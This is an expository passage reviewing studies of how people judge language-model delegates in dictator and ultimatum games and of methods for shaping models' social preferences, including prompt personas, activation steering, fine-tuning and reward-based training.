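Even a model that copied its owner perfectly might offend the people it dealt with. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples how appropriate decisions would be if made by a person or by a language model on a person's behalf. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. In the second, 1,505 people in the United States rated refusing each possible offer in an ultimatum game over $10. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings show what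 people think others consider appropriate.

The table gives average ratings for some of the amounts, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate):

| Amount for the other player | Person gives it | Model gives it | Person refuses a person's offer | Person refuses a model's offer | Model refuses a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
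| 2 | −0.42 | −0.59 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.47 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.59 |

Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both human and model dictators. But they rated the model lower than the human for every gift from nothing to £7, including the equal split, so they may object partly to delegating the decision at all. The gap was larger for stingy divisions than for generous ones. If a model gave £2 because its owner would have, people would disapprove more than if the owner had given the £2 herself.

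The wording of the first experiment may have exaggerated this. The options described the model itself as getting the money and did not mention the person it was acting for, so some participants may have been rating a model that kept money it had no use for. That would fit with the finding that nearly twice as many people considered giving away the whole £10 the most appropriate choice when the dictator was a model.

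In the ultimatum game, participants had no significant objection to a model refusing offers for its owner. They also did not find it more acceptable to refuse a low offer when a model had made it. They did find it more acceptable to refuse a model's offer of $6 or more, though they still rated such refusals as inappropriate on average. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model is unfair to its owner when it gives away too much.

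These are judgements, and behaviour may differ. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people refused low offers more often, and high offers less often, when they came from an AI rather than a person. An owner whose delegate makes low offers should probably give that experiment more weight than the ratings, because only a refusal costs her money.

### Instructions in the prompt

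The easiest way to change a model's preferences is to describe the desired ones in its prompt. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 such descriptions, or personas. These differed in how important money, equality and the environment were, and in how much the partner's money should count. For the 23 personas that allowed a comparison, the correlation between the estimated and intended weights was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the short tests.

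Extreme instructions worked best. Personas that were supposed to ignore the partner's money had an average *a* of 0.05 in the games, and those supposed to care only about the partner's money had 0.93. Moderate instructions were much less reliable. Personas meant to put a third of their weight on money put 0.47 on it, while those meant to put half on it put 0.48, and an intended *q* of −0.5 became −0.27. An instruction could also work in one game and fail in another. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

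Most people's social preferences are moderate, so a typical owner would ask for moderate weights on other people's payoffs, which prompts set badly. When Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, changing the instructions had little effect. They told it in one condition to be self-interested and in another to balance self-interest with what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It cooperated at high rates in both conditions, and its choices depended little on the payoffs.

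### Steering the model's internal activations

A designer can also change the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with prompting in Llama-3.3-70B, which played the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 tokens. Without intervention, the model began to accept offers at about 30 tokens. A prompt describing it as altruistic lowered this threshold to 10. Worked examples of other responders' decisions moved the threshold to between about 10 and 40, depending on how many examples ended in acceptance.

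To steer the model from inside, they recorded the activations in one of its layers, a long list of numbers, while it considered various offers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the model would accept. The probe's weights point in a direction **w**, and adding a multiple of it to the activations **h** changes what the later layers receive:

**h**′ = **h** + λ**w**

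Fan and colleagues could move the smallest acceptable offer between about 30 and 60 tokens by adjusting λ, which allowed finer steps than changing the persona. They could also shift choices by strengthening a single internal feature that an automatic labelling process had associated with altruism.

They call a responder that accepts low offers altruistic, but in Fehr and Schmidt's model a completely selfish responder accepts everything. They found a way to adjust something closer to α. By the formula for the smallest acceptable offer, thresholds of 10, 30 and 40 percent correspond to an α of 0.125, 0.75 and 2. The formula can't produce a threshold of 60 percent, because that would mean refusing some offers of more than half.

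The probe may not represent a social preference. Fan and colleagues trained it on the model's own acceptances and refusals, so pushing the activations in its direction could simply make the model more inclined to answer "accept". They did not try the steered model in any other social game. Testing it in a dictator game, where there is nothing to accept, would help show whether the probe captures a social preference or just a tendency to accept.

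### Training on one game

Fine-tuning permanently changes an existing model by training it further. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions to sequential prisoner's dilemmas. One version learned from solutions that were best for a selfish player, and a second, moral version learned from solutions for a player with a κ of 0.5 and no concern about inequality. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish version never matched a partner's cooperation, while the moral version did so 89 percent of the time.

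The training carried over poorly to the other two games. The selfish version returned money in 55 percent of trust games, although a selfish player never would. In the ultimatum game, the worst offer gave the responder 15 and the proposer 85, and refusing it left each with 10. Both a selfish player and one who follows only the moral rule would accept this offer. The original GPT-4o accepted it 54 percent of the time. Fine-tuning moved both versions away from the preferences they were supposed to learn, as the selfish version never accepted the offer and the moral version accepted it only 2 percent of the time.

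Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a very small model, with rewards instead of worked solutions. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 4 while the cooperator got nothing. One reward was the model's own points. Another encoded a norm of reciprocity by deducting 3 whenever the model defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round. A third was the sum of both players' points.

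The model trained on its own points learned to defect against an opponent that always copied the model's last move. This was short-sighted even for a selfish player, because steady cooperation with such an opponent earns 3 points a round and steady defection soon earns only 1. The model trained on the norm almost never defected against a cooperator, and the one trained on the sum learned to cooperate.

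Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other games with new names for the actions. The norm carried over well. The model rewarded for the total payoff kept cooperating whatever the payoffs, even in a game where defecting would have produced a larger total. Its training didn't require it to use the payoffs, because cooperating always raises the total in the original game, from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects. A model that always cooperates therefore gets as much reward there as one that calculates the total each time.

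The norm also has a practical advantage, because checking it requires only the opponent's last move and not everyone's payoffs.

### Cooperation without being exploited

A delegate that always cooperates is easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints made language models more cooperative but also more exploitable. By contrast, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that training several open models, each on its own payoff, made them greedy in all three of the study's two-player games, although they had initially tended to cooperate. The trained agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that was too trusting when it reasoned only briefly.

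In one of these games, two players repeatedly divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. If their requests for an item exceed the supply, they share it in proportion to what they asked for. Suppose there are 10 hats and 10 books, one player values hats at 10 and books at 1, and the other has the opposite values. These are the payoffs if each can request either only the item she values more or everything:

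| | Other requests only his favourite | Other requests everything |
|---|---|---|
| **She requests only her favourite** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **She requests everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and models trained on their own payoffs learn to ask for too much.

To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which leaves the reward alone and changes the policy update. An ordinary update depends only on the agent's own *advantage*, meaning how much better it did at a given step than expected. The new method adds a second term, proportional to

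(the agent's recent advantages) × (the other player's advantage now)

This term favours actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt him when the agent has been doing badly. The product resembles the part of Rabin's utility that multiplies the other player's kindness by one's own. But it depends on how well the agent has done, whatever the reason, so an agent that had hurt itself with a foolish move would be pushed to retaliate just as if its partner had cheated it.

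Models trained this way earned higher combined payoffs in all three games than models trained only on their own payoffs. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a greedy model against it, the greedy model could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. Training requires both players' rewards, but the trained model acts only on what it can observe, so its owner could use it to bargain with strangers whose rewards she doesn't know.
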